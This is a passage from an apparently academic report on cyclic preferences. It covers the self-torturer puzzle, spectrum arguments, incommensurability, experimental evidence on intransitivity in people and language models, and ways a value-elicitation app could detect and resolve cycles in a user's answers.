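Quinn thinks the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one step further when he gets there. This does not require him to change his preferences. Like McClennen, Quinn rejects the idea that only the choices still ahead matter. The cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense if the self-torturer would be content with some moderate setting when choosing from all the settings on the dial.

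One can instead deny that every advance is an improvement. Davidson and colleagues had already considered sequences in which nobody can detect a difference between neighbours. They do not require a rational person to detect one, but if she holds the first member to be more valuable than the last, she must also hold that the value differs somewhere along the way. The self-torturer's own figures support this. Avoiding the pain at 1,000 is worth at least $10,000,000 to him, an average of at least $10,000 for each of the 1,000 steps, and he receives $10,000 per step. If the total harm of the pain is the sum of the harms from each step, at least one step must harm him at least as much as the $10,000 benefits him.

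Quinn's defenders can answer that pain is bad because of how it feels, so a step the man cannot feel does not make him worse off. But he can tell neighbouring settings apart indirectly, which weakens this answer. Setting 1 feels the same as 0 and setting 1,000 does not, so somewhere between them a setting he cannot distinguish from 0 must be followed by one he can. Gustafsson makes the same point about cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. An indirect difference gives the man a reason to treat the two settings as different, but it doesn't show that the lower one is worth $10,000 more.

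Other replies accept his preferences but dispute what follows from them. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that in every instance advancing satisfies the man's preferences better than staying, but argues that in some instances he still ought not to advance, because advancing fails in another respect. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that the usual summary of the puzzle, in which a series of rational choices predictably leads him to something worse than he began with, is very misleading. She thinks the puzzle reveals a neglected dimension of instrumental rationality. If either is right, the man can have cyclic preferences and still have good reason to stop.

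### Spectrum arguments

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued in the 1990s that the relation "better than" can itself contain cycles, not only people's preferences. Their examples, known as spectrum arguments, connect two extremes by many small steps. In a version with invented numbers, the first option is a year of torture and the second is two years of slightly milder pain. Most people would rather have the first. Each later option doubles the duration again and makes the pain slightly milder, until after 25 steps it is a mild headache that lasts about 34 million years. If the shorter pain is better at every step and "better" is transitive, the year of torture is better than the headache. But many people are sure that the headache is better, however long it lasts. If people are right about each of these pairs, the 26 options form a cycle.

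Temkin's explanation, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), is that the considerations relevant to a comparison may depend on what is compared. When two pains are almost equally intense, duration matters and we add it up. When one is torture and the other a headache, we compare them by intensity, and no duration makes the headache worse than the torture. Temkin contrasts this essentially comparative view with the view that each option has a degree of goodness fixed by its own features. If goodness is fixed in this way, "better than" cannot form a cycle, just as "taller than" cannot. The comparative view doesn't guarantee that comparisons made by different standards will be consistent with each other. Mr S. reasons in the same way, since he chooses between neighbouring posts by prestige and between the two extremes by salary.

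John Broome replies in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that "better than" is transitive because of what it means, just as "taller than" is. He also distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, and nobody has experienced 34 million years of headache. If the first point is correct, betterness cannot form a cycle. A person could still have all 26 preferences, but at least one of them would fail to match what is better.

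Alex Voorhoeve (2008) places the error in the comparisons between neighbours. He argues that people compare such options by similarity. They disregard the feature on which two options are nearly alike, here intensity, and decide by the one on which they clearly differ, here duration. This shortcut saves effort but ignores a small loss at every step, and 25 small losses can add up to a large one. The shortcut would produce cyclic preferences whether or not the options really formed a cycle, so the intuitions are poor evidence that they do. In earlier work, Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2003) compare the spectrum argument to Zeno's paradox. For every pain there may be a milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough, yet the steps may never reach a headache. Suppose torture has an intensity of 100 and trivial pains have an intensity of 10 or less. If each step only halves the distance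 to 10, the intensities are 55, 32.5, 21.25 and so on, always above 10. The spectrum argument therefore needs steps that do not shrink in this way.

Jacob Nebel (2018) constructs similar spectra from combinations of good and bad experiences and argues that the same reasoning implies that something good is worse than something that is not good. He takes this to be impossible, so some step in the reasoning must be wrong. His argument doesn't identify the step, but it makes Temkin's position harder to defend, because giving up transitivity is no longer enough to accommodate all the intuitions.

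Toby Handfield (2014) suggests that some neighbours in the spectrum may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. One such pair is enough to prevent a cycle. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) later showed that when the two ends of the spectrum are very far apart in value, the incommensurability has to be very strong. Even making the milder of two barely different pains much longer would not settle which was worse, which is hard to believe.

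Voorhoeve's explanation is the most useful one for judging a person's record, because it predicts where her answers will go wrong.

### Why incommensurable values leave gaps

Incommensurability on its own does not produce cycles. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A career in law and a career as a clarinettist may be an example. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one, so if it is not better, the original two were not equally good.

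A diagram of these preferences has one arrow, from the better-paid legal career to the ordinary one, and no arrow between either legal career and the musical one. A cycle needs an arrow at every step, so there is none here. Ruth Chang (2002) argues that such options are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Parity ranks neither option above the other, so it adds no arrow. The preferences violate Suzumura's condition only if a program records the missing arrows as ties, because the better-paid legal career then beats the ordinary one, which ties with music, which ties with the better-paid legal career.

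Gaps in preference can still lead to a loss. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and an orange, and still has none if taking the apple means losing a cent. She may swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the apple less a cent. But Gustafsson points out that nothing in her preferences requires the second swap. She may keep the orange, and then the exploiter has merely traded one fruit for another. Mr S.'s preferences, by contrast, require him to pay.

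### From options to values

An exploiter cannot sell Frank "privacy before recognition" the way one could sell Mr S. a professorship. Gustafsson's fifth premise requires that somebody could make the offers, and he discusses preferences for which nobody could, because one of the comparisons corresponds to no possible choice. His remedy is to redescribe the options until a choice is possible. To do the same with values, we need, for each value, an option that provides it.

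The city race from the previous section has such options. Each of the three actions serves one value, so Frank prefers silence to a public post, the post to telling the marshals, and telling the marshals to silence. Suppose Gimli is set to silence and the app's owner lets Frank pay 10 cents to keep this setting, switch to public posts for free, or switch to the marshals for free. By the same reasoning as Mr S., Frank pays 10 cents for the setting he already has.

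When options serve several values at once, Frank's cyclic value preferences may not produce a cycle among the options. If all the available settings are equally secure, only his comparison between privacy and recognition matters, and one comparison cannot form a cycle. If one setting is better than a second on every value, and the second is better than a third on every value, he can rank all three without weighing one value against another. In both cases, no one can exploit the cycle in his value preferences.

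A person's preferences among options can also form a cycle even if his ranking of values has none. Rabinowicz shows this with a person who ranks two considerations strictly but ignores small differences in the more important one. Suppose Frank ranks privacy above recognition and lets recognition decide only when two settings are about equally private. Gimli can share Frank's location with 100, 150 or 200 people. For privacy, Frank ignores a difference of 50 people but not one of 100. He then prefers 150 to 100 and 200 to 150 for the recognition, and 100 to 200 for the privacy. His record contains only the comparison between privacy and recognition, so it passes any check for cycles, but an exploiter could still money-pump him.

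Counting values has the same effect. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, a person compares 100 options in 100 respects and prefers whichever is better in more of them. The options have a consistent ranking in each respect, and each step leads to an option that is better in 99 of the 100, but the steps lead back to the first option. So the no-cycle assumption of 2020 is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a user from a money pump.

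The arguments that cycles can be reasonable also differ in how well they apply to moral values. The self-torturer and the spectrum arguments need long chains of options that barely differ, and no such chain leads from privacy to recognition, so they give little support to a cycle among three or four distinct values. Temkin's comparative view fits better, because in Frank's first cycle, at the olympiad, each pair of values made a different consideration prominent.

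Whether such a cycle is irrational depends on what the comparisons mean. If "recognition before privacy" means that recognition is more important to Frank in this context, as in Schwartz's account of values, then each value has a degree of importance and at least one comparison in the cycle must be wrong. If it means that Frank would give up some privacy for some recognition, each answer is about a particular trade-off, and three such answers can form a cycle without any being mistaken. Ajmeri and colleagues write only that one value is preferred to the other, which is compatible with both readings.

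## How often people's preferences are cyclic

Gimli's designer needs to know how often to expect cyclic preferences, whether or not they are irrational. Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in people's choices since the 1950s and still disagree about how many of those they have found are real.

### Three considerations, three orders

Suppose Frank looks at his values at the olympiad from three points of view, each of which gives him a consistent ranking:

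| Consideration | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| His future as a mathematician | Recognition | Privacy | Pleasure |
| His mother's peace of mind | Privacy | Pleasure | Recognition |
| His enjoyment of the trip | Pleasure | Recognition | Privacy |

If he settles each pair by the majority of considerations, recognition beats privacy, privacy beats pleasure, and pleasure beats recognition, each by two to one. This is the cycle from this report's opening example, although none of the three rankings contains a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in majority voting in 1785.

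Three values can be ranked in 6 ways, so rankings based on three different considerations can combine in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Of these combinations, 12 lead to a cycle. If the rankings were random, a cycle would therefore occur about 5.6% of the time.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from his experiment on such preferences that in many economic situations no utility scale can represent what people prefer, even approximately, because such a scale requires transitivity. But Tversky (1969), reviewing the evidence in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed May's study among seven that had failed to detect any significant violation of transitivity.

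Frank could also reach a cycle by thinking too little. Suppose he compares two values by recalling one occasion for each and asking which occasion had more at stake. He may recall different occasions for the next comparison, so his answers can form a cycle. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, studied a similar procedure for options with uncertain outcomes, where a person draws one outcome from each option and compares the two. They proved that the probability of a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30%, which is slightly more than the 25% when coin tosses decide the comparisons.

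### Small differences that add up

In the previous section, Frank ignored small losses of privacy and so preferred each setting to the one before it, until the last was worse than the first. Tversky tested whether people ignore small differences in this way. His example is an employer who thinks intelligence is far more important than experience. Because intelligence tests are unreliable, the employer ignores gaps of up to 3 points between applicants' scores and chooses the more experienced applicant.

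For his main experiment, Tversky made five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. The cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences easy to ignore. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices suggested that they might follow the rule. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier choices.

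One participant chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time between each pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight participants contained a cycle, and five of these results were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student explained that he took the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

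In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and this time he also adjusted the spacing of the applicants to the students' own thresholds. Of the possible triples of applicants, 30.7% formed a cycle, compared with the 19.9% he expected if the students had transitive preferences but answered noisily. None of the students had noticed their cycles. When shown his, one student said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but then agreed that the rule behind them was a reasonable way to choose.

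Tversky picked both the people and the options to produce cycles, so these figures don't estimate how common cycles are. He wrote that he was asking whether reliable cycles could occur, and under what conditions. The options made a large difference. When 36 other students chose between gambles within each of three sets, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original set, 6 when the chances of winning were further apart, and 8 when the prizes were closer together.

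People can also form cycles without ignoring anything. Suppose three settings of Gimli differ in how much they give Frank of each value:

| Setting | Privacy | Recognition | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with Y, X scores 2 points higher on security and 1 point lower on each of the other two values. If Frank adds these differences, he gets 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and all three settings tie. But he may give one large difference more weight than two small ones. If he squares each difference and keeps its sign, he gets 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so he prefers X to Y. By the same calculation, he prefers Y to Z and Z to X. If he instead counts the values on which each setting is better, as in the majority rule above, the cycle is reversed.

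Tversky proved that if a person compares options on three or more dimensions, one dimension at a time, and adds up the differences, her preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only when each difference counts in exact proportion to its size. Otherwise, her preferences among some possible options form a cycle, though she may never encounter those options.

He also thought that the way options are presented affects how people compare them. Voters are more likely to form an overall judgement of each candidate if they hear each one's whole programme in turn, and more likely to compare candidates issue by issue if they hear all of them on one issue before moving to the next. Replacing ratings with pairwise questions may therefore reveal cycles that ratings would hide, and may also create cycles by encouraging people to compare options one feature at a time.

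### Counting circular triads

Three values that form a cycle are a circular triad. With a complete set of strict answers, we can count the circular triads without examining every triple. Let w(v) be the number of values that v beats. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one value beats the other two, and each value v does this in w(v)(w(v) − 1)/2 triples. If we subtract all these from the total number of triples, only the circular ones are left:

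circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(v)(w(v) − 1)/2

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used this count in 1940 for their coefficient of consistency, which compares it with the largest number possible.

Suppose Frank prefers recognition to privacy and pleasure, privacy to pleasure and security, pleasure to security, and security to recognition. Recognition and privacy each beat two values, and pleasure and security each beat one. Four values form four triples, so the number of circular triads is 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2. One contains recognition, privacy and security, and the other contains recognition, pleasure and security. Neither would be circular if Frank preferred recognition to security.

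Frank's two circular triads are the most that four values allow. Random answers would produce two 37.5% of the time, and would produce a ranking, which has none, equally often, so neither count shows whether a person answered at random. The count is more informative when there are more values. Ten values form 120 triples, and random answers make 30 of them circular on average, so a person with only five circular triads is clearly not answering at random.

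The number of circular triads is a poor measure of how far a person's preferences are from a ranking, though. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except for one pair. If she prefers 0 to 2, she has one circular triad. If she instead prefers 0 to 101, she has 100. In both cases, reversing a single answer would give a ranking. With ten values, there are 45 pairwise comparisons, and reversing one answer in a ranking creates from zero to eight circular triads, one for each value ranked between the two.

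### Slips of the pen

In May's study and many later ones, each participant compared every pair only once. A cycle in such a record may come from a slip. Suppose Frank really ranks recognition first, privacy second and pleasure third, but gives the wrong answer with probability e each time, independently of his other answers. He produces a cycle if he gets only the comparison between recognition and pleasure wrong, or if he gets only that comparison right. The total probability is

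e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

With a 10% error rate, 9% of his records would be cyclic. If he ranked ten values with the same error rate, he would produce about 11 circular triads on average, despite having a perfect ranking in mind.

Asking people the same questions again separates slips from real cycles, because someone who holds a cycle will usually repeat it. Suppose that 1 person in 100 holds the cycle recognition ≻ privacy ≻ pleasure ≻ recognition, that the other 99 are spread evenly over the six rankings, and that everyone has a 10% chance of error on each comparison. Then about 14% of the people who give this cycle in a single round of questions actually hold it, compared with about 62% of those who give it in two rounds out of two and about 94% of those who give it in three out of three. These figures assume that errors in one round do not affect the next. Someone who remembers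 her earlier answers and sticks to them would look more certain than she is, which is why Tversky mixed in other gambles.

Error is not always a satisfying explanation for cyclic choices, however. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti (1993) could explain such choices as transitive preferences plus error, but only with estimated error rates that sometimes exceeded 25%. Rates that high would mean that people get a large share of their own preferences wrong.

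Forced choices can also make people's preferences look cyclic when they are not. Suppose Frank holds three values equal, or cannot decide between them, but has to name a winner for each pair. If he chooses at random, his three answers will form a cycle one time in four, although he has no strict preferences that could form one. Asking him repeatedly helps here too, since he will not keep giving the same cycle unless something other than his values decides his answers.

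### Rankings that change from day to day

People's answers may also vary without any error, because their preferences change. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places before each of their meetings. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. Her majority choices form a cycle. Yet on any given day she ranked the places without a cycle, by how near they were to the classroom where she had just taught. The ranking changed because she taught in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

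Unlike Frank's record, Jim's comparisons leave out the context. If he had tagged each one with the day of the week, he would have found three rankings and no cycle. Gimli could make the same mistake if its contexts were too broad. For example, Frank may rank his values differently before and after his olympiad results come out, while Gimli stores all his comparisons under "olympiad".

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows for such changes. They assume that a person has some strict ranking on each occasion and may have a different one on the next. Let P(A, B) be the share of occasions on which she chooses A over B. The share on which she ranks A above B and also B above C must be at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1, because the two shares have to overlap by that much. On all those occasions she must rank A above C. So

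P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

Jim's adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices form a ranking, but she fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which means no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages.

Someone with cyclic preferences can still pass this test. Suppose a person chooses in line with her cycle with the same probability p for each of its three pairs. The left side of the inequality is then p + p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only if p is above 2/3. She would therefore pass if she chose against her cycle a third of the time. If she did so only 10% of the time, the left side would be 1.7, and a modest number of repetitions would reveal the cycle.

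### Do the laboratory cycles survive?

Tversky's most cyclic participants still appear to fail this test. The participant described above chose the $5.00 gamble over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one over the $4.00 gamble 60% of the time, and the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble 15% of the time. This gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But with 20 choices per pair, an excess can arise by chance, so the result needs a significance test.

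Tversky's test used the wrong statistical distribution. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected it in 1985, only one of the violations Tversky had reported remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues (2005) again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it did not consider that people might switch between rankings. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) give a related reason why the controversy continues: Tversky's analysis did not let each participant have a different true order.

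Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 datasets, including May's, that each combined the choices of many participants. In 12 of them the choices fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows, but only four of these results were statistically significant, and a 5% error rate would produce about five by chance. Combining people's choices can hide cycles, however, which weakens this support for transitivity. If half of a group held a cycle in one direction and half in the other, every pair would split evenly and the group would pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues put more weight on studies that tested the same person repeatedly. Across both kinds of data, they conclude that violations are no more frequent than the test's error rate would produce.

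Some later evidence points the other way. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries inspired by a paradox about which of two lotteries is likelier to pay more. For example, lottery A might pay $2, $4 or $9, lottery B $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. All three pay $5 on average, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes. Anyone who always prefers the lottery likelier to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations based on variable but transitive preferences.

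Researchers still disagree about the evidence as a whole. *Risky decision making* (2016) describes the earlier evidence for systematic cycles as not decisive, whereas Singh and Davidov treat intransitivity as a recurring finding whose frequency is disputed. The safest reading is that cycles are rare with ordinary options and can become common when someone designs the options to produce them. Nobody designs Frank's values to produce cycles, which gives Gimli some reason to expect few of them.

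### Moral choices

Choices between gambles may be a poor guide to moral choices, which people have less practice making and often feel torn about. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites research in moral psychology that found two kinds of inconsistency. People's first few answers to moral dilemmas can conflict, before they have settled on a view. People who are undecided may also answer similar cases differently.

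In a study by Boerstler and colleagues (2024), laypeople decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one question, both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years, while patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. A participant may well start by considering only how long each patient has waited, then notice after a few questions that dependents matter to her too. Her early and late answers could then form a cycle, even though her preferences were never cyclic at any one time.

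Keswani and colleagues simulated how such changes affect a program that chooses each question based on earlier answers. After a number of questions, their artificial participants simplified their preferences, made them more complex, or replaced them entirely. One of the two methods for choosing questions recovered well when cases had few features. When cases had many features and the change was drastic, both methods did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes worse, because they relied on outdated answers. Choosing questions based on earlier answers still saved effort when the answers were noisy, but when the preferences themselves varied, it did so only if the variation was small.

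Participants in the kidney study compared patients, and those in Tversky's experiments compared gambles and applicants, but neither group compared values. A participant who gives the kidney to patient A may put family responsibilities first, or fairness to those who have waited, or she may think that both favor patient A. As with Frank's location settings, even a proven cycle among patients would not establish a cycle among her values. We also can't infer the rate of cycles among values from the rate among gambles, because Tversky's rule about small differences barely applies to four distinct values. When people in one project judged which of two values is wiser in a given situation, their combined answers contained almost no cycles.

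### Priorities about a whole policy

Questions that are too narrow can also make the answers of someone with orderly priorities look inconsistent. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges decision rules, each of which specifies what a machine does in every case it may encounter. The person has several priorities, each of which ranks all possible rules completely and transitively, with ties allowed. But the machine's designer asks about only one case at a time.

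This works if a priority's implications for one case do not depend on the other cases. But people also care about proportionality, equality and equal treatment, which concern the rule as a whole. For example, someone who doesn't want a self-driving car to harm protected groups disproportionately cannot say whom it should spare in one accident without knowing whom it spares in the others.

Frank could have a priority of this kind about his own values. Suppose he considers the three pairwise conflicts between recognition, privacy and pleasure, and wants no value to lose every conflict it is in. Three conflicts produce three wins, so each value must win exactly once. Of the eight possible sets of answers, only the two cycles meet this condition. The other six are rankings, which fail because the last value loses to both of the others. Frank would give cyclic answers deliberately and repeat them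 whenever Gimli asked, although his priority orders the eight sets without any cycle, with the two cycles first and the six rankings tied behind them.

Gimli could not learn this reason from his three answers. Flanigan and Si show that the standard methods, which assume that each case stands alone, completely erase the most strongly rule-wide priorities. They also show that even a learner who suspects such priorities exist cannot detect them from comparisons within single cases.

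Their model also covers a person whose priorities conflict within a single case. In their example, a trolley will kill either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. She wants to protect her family and to save as many people as possible, and she may not regard either answer as right. She may also have no answer if the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, because nothing she cares about is at stake.

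If she has to choose anyway, her recorded answers depend on how she chooses. If Frank is torn between all three values and falls back on whatever his mother would say, his answers may form a ranking that hides the conflict. If he picks at random, some of his records will be cyclic. If he always picks the value named first, the questions "recognition or privacy?", "privacy or pleasure?" and "pleasure or recognition?" will produce a cycle every time. This cycle would look genuine if Gimli repeated the questions in the same words, so it should also vary the order in which it names the values.

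Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision at random, with a bias, or by one overriding priority, and tested a learning program designed for people who resolved it differently. The program's accuracy fell a lot on some measures and a little on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the program needed considerably fewer questions, even if they did not say whether they were torn or indifferent. If real people use a "can't decide" box as the simulation assumes, it would reduce the number of questions needed as well as prevent some false cycles.

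### Cycles in language models' choices

Researchers have tested language models on moral values more directly, since a model can answer thousands of questions. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, used GPT-4o to write dilemmas that escalate over five steps, and kept 3,302 after a manual check. In one, the reader finds a wallet while short of money, then faces a stranger who claims it, and later a threat of violence. Three language models labelled each action with one value from Schwartz's list and, separately, one from moral foundations theory. Nine models then chose between the actions, and Wu and colleagues calculated how often the models chose each value over each of the others.

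They report that the models' preferences are not transitive, but their main example does not support this. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity in 59% of cases, sanctity over fairness in 57%, and care over fairness in 52%. These figures fit a ranking of care first, sanctity second and fairness third. The preference for care over fairness is weaker than one might expect from the other two, but a cycle would require the model to choose fairness over care more often than not.

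The results for Schwartz's values include clearer cases. The table gives the share of choices in which the first value won.

| Comparison | GLM-4-Air | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction over conformity | 65% | 61% | 63% |
| Conformity over stimulation | 77% | 83% | 79% |
| Stimulation over self-direction | 80% | 60% | 60% |

All three columns are cycles. Claude 3.5 Haiku also put tradition before conformity (73%), conformity before stimulation (83%), and stimulation before tradition (75%). For the other models that Wu and colleagues list with this second triad, tradition and stimulation split 50–50. Those results form a cycle only in Suzumura's wider sense, and only if an even split counts as a tie.

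Even the clear cases do not show that a model's value preferences are cyclic within one context. Each row of the table draws on different dilemmas. An action that served self-direction might compete with conformity in one story and with stimulation in another, and the stakes could have differed too. The models' input also included the earlier steps of each story and their own previous choices, so the context kept changing. Each action has only one value label, which leaves out any other values it affects. These results resemble Frank's combined answers about conferences and family more than a cycle in one context.

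When researchers repeatedly ask a language model to compare the same items, the average of its answers can be cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that the answers may come from several orderings, none of them cyclic, and that combining these orderings creates the cycle, as with Condorcet's voters and Jim's adviser.

Cycles also seem to become rarer as models improve. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), more capable models were less likely to produce cycles in choices based on questions from the website Quora, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option stood in a particular position, as Frank did when he always picked the value named first. Among the 14 models without a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically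 significant. On a second set of choices, based on professional tasks, the correlation among models without a strong position bias was only −0.25 and could easily be due to chance. The models that Wu and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not show the same cycles.

Models' answers are also poor evidence about how consistent people are, because models vary much less. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave eight models 14 kidney decisions that people had made in an earlier study, and ran each model 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers, and the models did so in between 0.24% and 6.19%. Part of this gap arises because the human figure includes disagreement between people, while each model's figure comes from repeated runs of one system. But models also rarely chose an option such as flipping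 a coin when it was available, and people chose it more often. Answers that vary can form cycles by accident, so an undecided person may produce several, while a model that almost always gives the same answer will produce few.

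## Removing a cycle

Suppose Gimli has checked Frank's record for the night race and found the cycle privacy ≻ recognition ≻ security ≻ privacy. No weights fit this cycle, so the record has to change before Gimli can use VIKOR. Gimli can ask Frank to revise his answers, divide the context, drop an answer, or fit scores to all three answers at once. A careful designer would try these in that order, because the first two let Frank settle the matter himself, by revising an answer or explaining what he had in mind, while the last two leave the decision to a program.

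### Asking again

Gimli can show Frank the three answers together, explain that no ranking fits them, and ask whether he wants to change any. If one was a mistake, Frank can reverse it, and reversing any one of them makes the answers fit a ranking.

Frank may prefer to soften an answer to a tie, but this does not work. If he now calls security and privacy equal, the record is privacy ≻ recognition, recognition ≻ security, security ~ privacy. This violates Suzumura's condition, because the two strict answers together put privacy above security. Softening two answers fails in the same way, so ties help only if Frank calls all three values equal. Gimli therefore has to check the record again after every revision.

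The wording of the question may also affect Frank's answer. One of Tversky's students, shown his own cycle, first thought it was a mistake and then defended the rule behind it. If Gimli presents the cycle as an error, Frank may change an answer just to get rid of the message. Gimli should offer "Keep all three" as a choice on the screen, and it should vary the order of the answers so that Frank doesn't simply give up the last one.

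With one user and three answers, Gimli can show him everything, but the organisers of a public consultation have to choose whom to ask. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, using the same Dutch energy consultation as Lera-Leri and colleagues. They looked for conflicts between what residents chose and the reasons they gave. For example, a resident might support a subsidy for solar panels that the program associates with sustainability, but give only economic efficiency as a reason.

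Liscio and colleagues' program ranks five values twice for each resident, once from the points the resident gave to the policy options and once from how often each value appears in the resident's written reasons. Where choices and reasons conflict, the program gives priority to the reasons. They base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that someone who values a thing treats it as a reason when deliberating, so the values behind a considered choice should appear in the explanation.

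To test the rankings, two evaluators read residents' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each resident put first. Both evaluators judged 269 of the comparisons but agreed on only 122. On those 122, a method that combined choices and reasons came 2.64 times closer to their judgements than the ranking from choices alone. Using reasons alone did almost as well. The choices-only ranking was a weak baseline because the program treated cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policy options and so put it first for every resident.

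To decide whom to ask, Liscio and colleagues measure the distance between a resident's two rankings. Each pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings order it in opposite ways, and 1 if the pair is tied in only one of them. With five values, the distance is at most 20. In each round, the program picks the 39 residents with the largest distances, gets the correct value labels for the reasons they wrote, and retrains the language model that identifies values in the texts. The researchers simulated this with labels annotators had already assigned, and did not contact any residents.

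The strategy did no better than picking residents at random. It mostly picked people who had written little. If a resident's reasons mention none of the five values, all five tie in one ranking, and the distance to a strict ranking is 10. The average distance was 8.0, so a resident who never contradicted themselves can look more conflicted than average. Gimli should avoid this error by counting only answers that contradict each other.

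This is weak evidence for showing people their cycles. The simulated question was whether the program had understood a resident's reasons, and Liscio and colleagues leave direct questions about pairs of values to future work. They also define a person's value system as a ranking, so it cannot contain a cycle like Frank's. They suggest replacing their table of values and options with a table of pairwise comparisons, which would allow non-transitive preferences.

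### Splitting the context

Frank may answer that it depends. When he put security before privacy, he imagined his family seeing his location. When he put recognition before security, he imagined the public seeing it, and he had the public in mind for privacy before recognition too. Gimli can then replace "race" with two narrower contexts:

- race, family sees the location: security ≻ privacy
- race, public sees the location: privacy ≻ recognition, recognition ≻ security

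Neither context contains a cycle, and Gimli can use the public one to test Frank's explanation. Frank's two answers in that context imply that he puts privacy before security when the public can see him. If he confirms this, his original answers were about two different situations. If he still puts security first, the cycle returns in the public context, and separating the two contexts has not explained it.

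Gimli should ask the missing questions rather than copy answers from the old context. Such copying is common in databases, where a preference recorded for Italy also holds in Naples unless Naples has its own. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (2025) defends giving specific preferences priority over general ones, and also argues that preferences should be transitive because cycles can make it impossible to identify the best answers. For Frank, these two aims conflict. Suppose Gimli keeps privacy ≻ recognition and recognition ≻ security as general answers for the race, and stores security ≻ privacy for when Frank's family is watching. The answers concern different pairs, as they did when Grace came to the conference, so none overrides another and the cycle returns.

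Splitting can also remove too much. Suppose Gimli gave every pair its own context, such as "at the race, when choosing between privacy and recognition". Each context would contain only one comparison and so no cycle. Every user would satisfy the no-cycle assumption whatever she had answered, so the assumption would give no information about anyone. The record would also be of little use, because no context would cover a choice among all three values.

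Philosophers have met the same problem with preferences between options, where anyone can explain away a cycle by describing the options more finely. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone climbing. Maurice can deny that this is a cycle by saying that staying at home after turning down a climb is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome.

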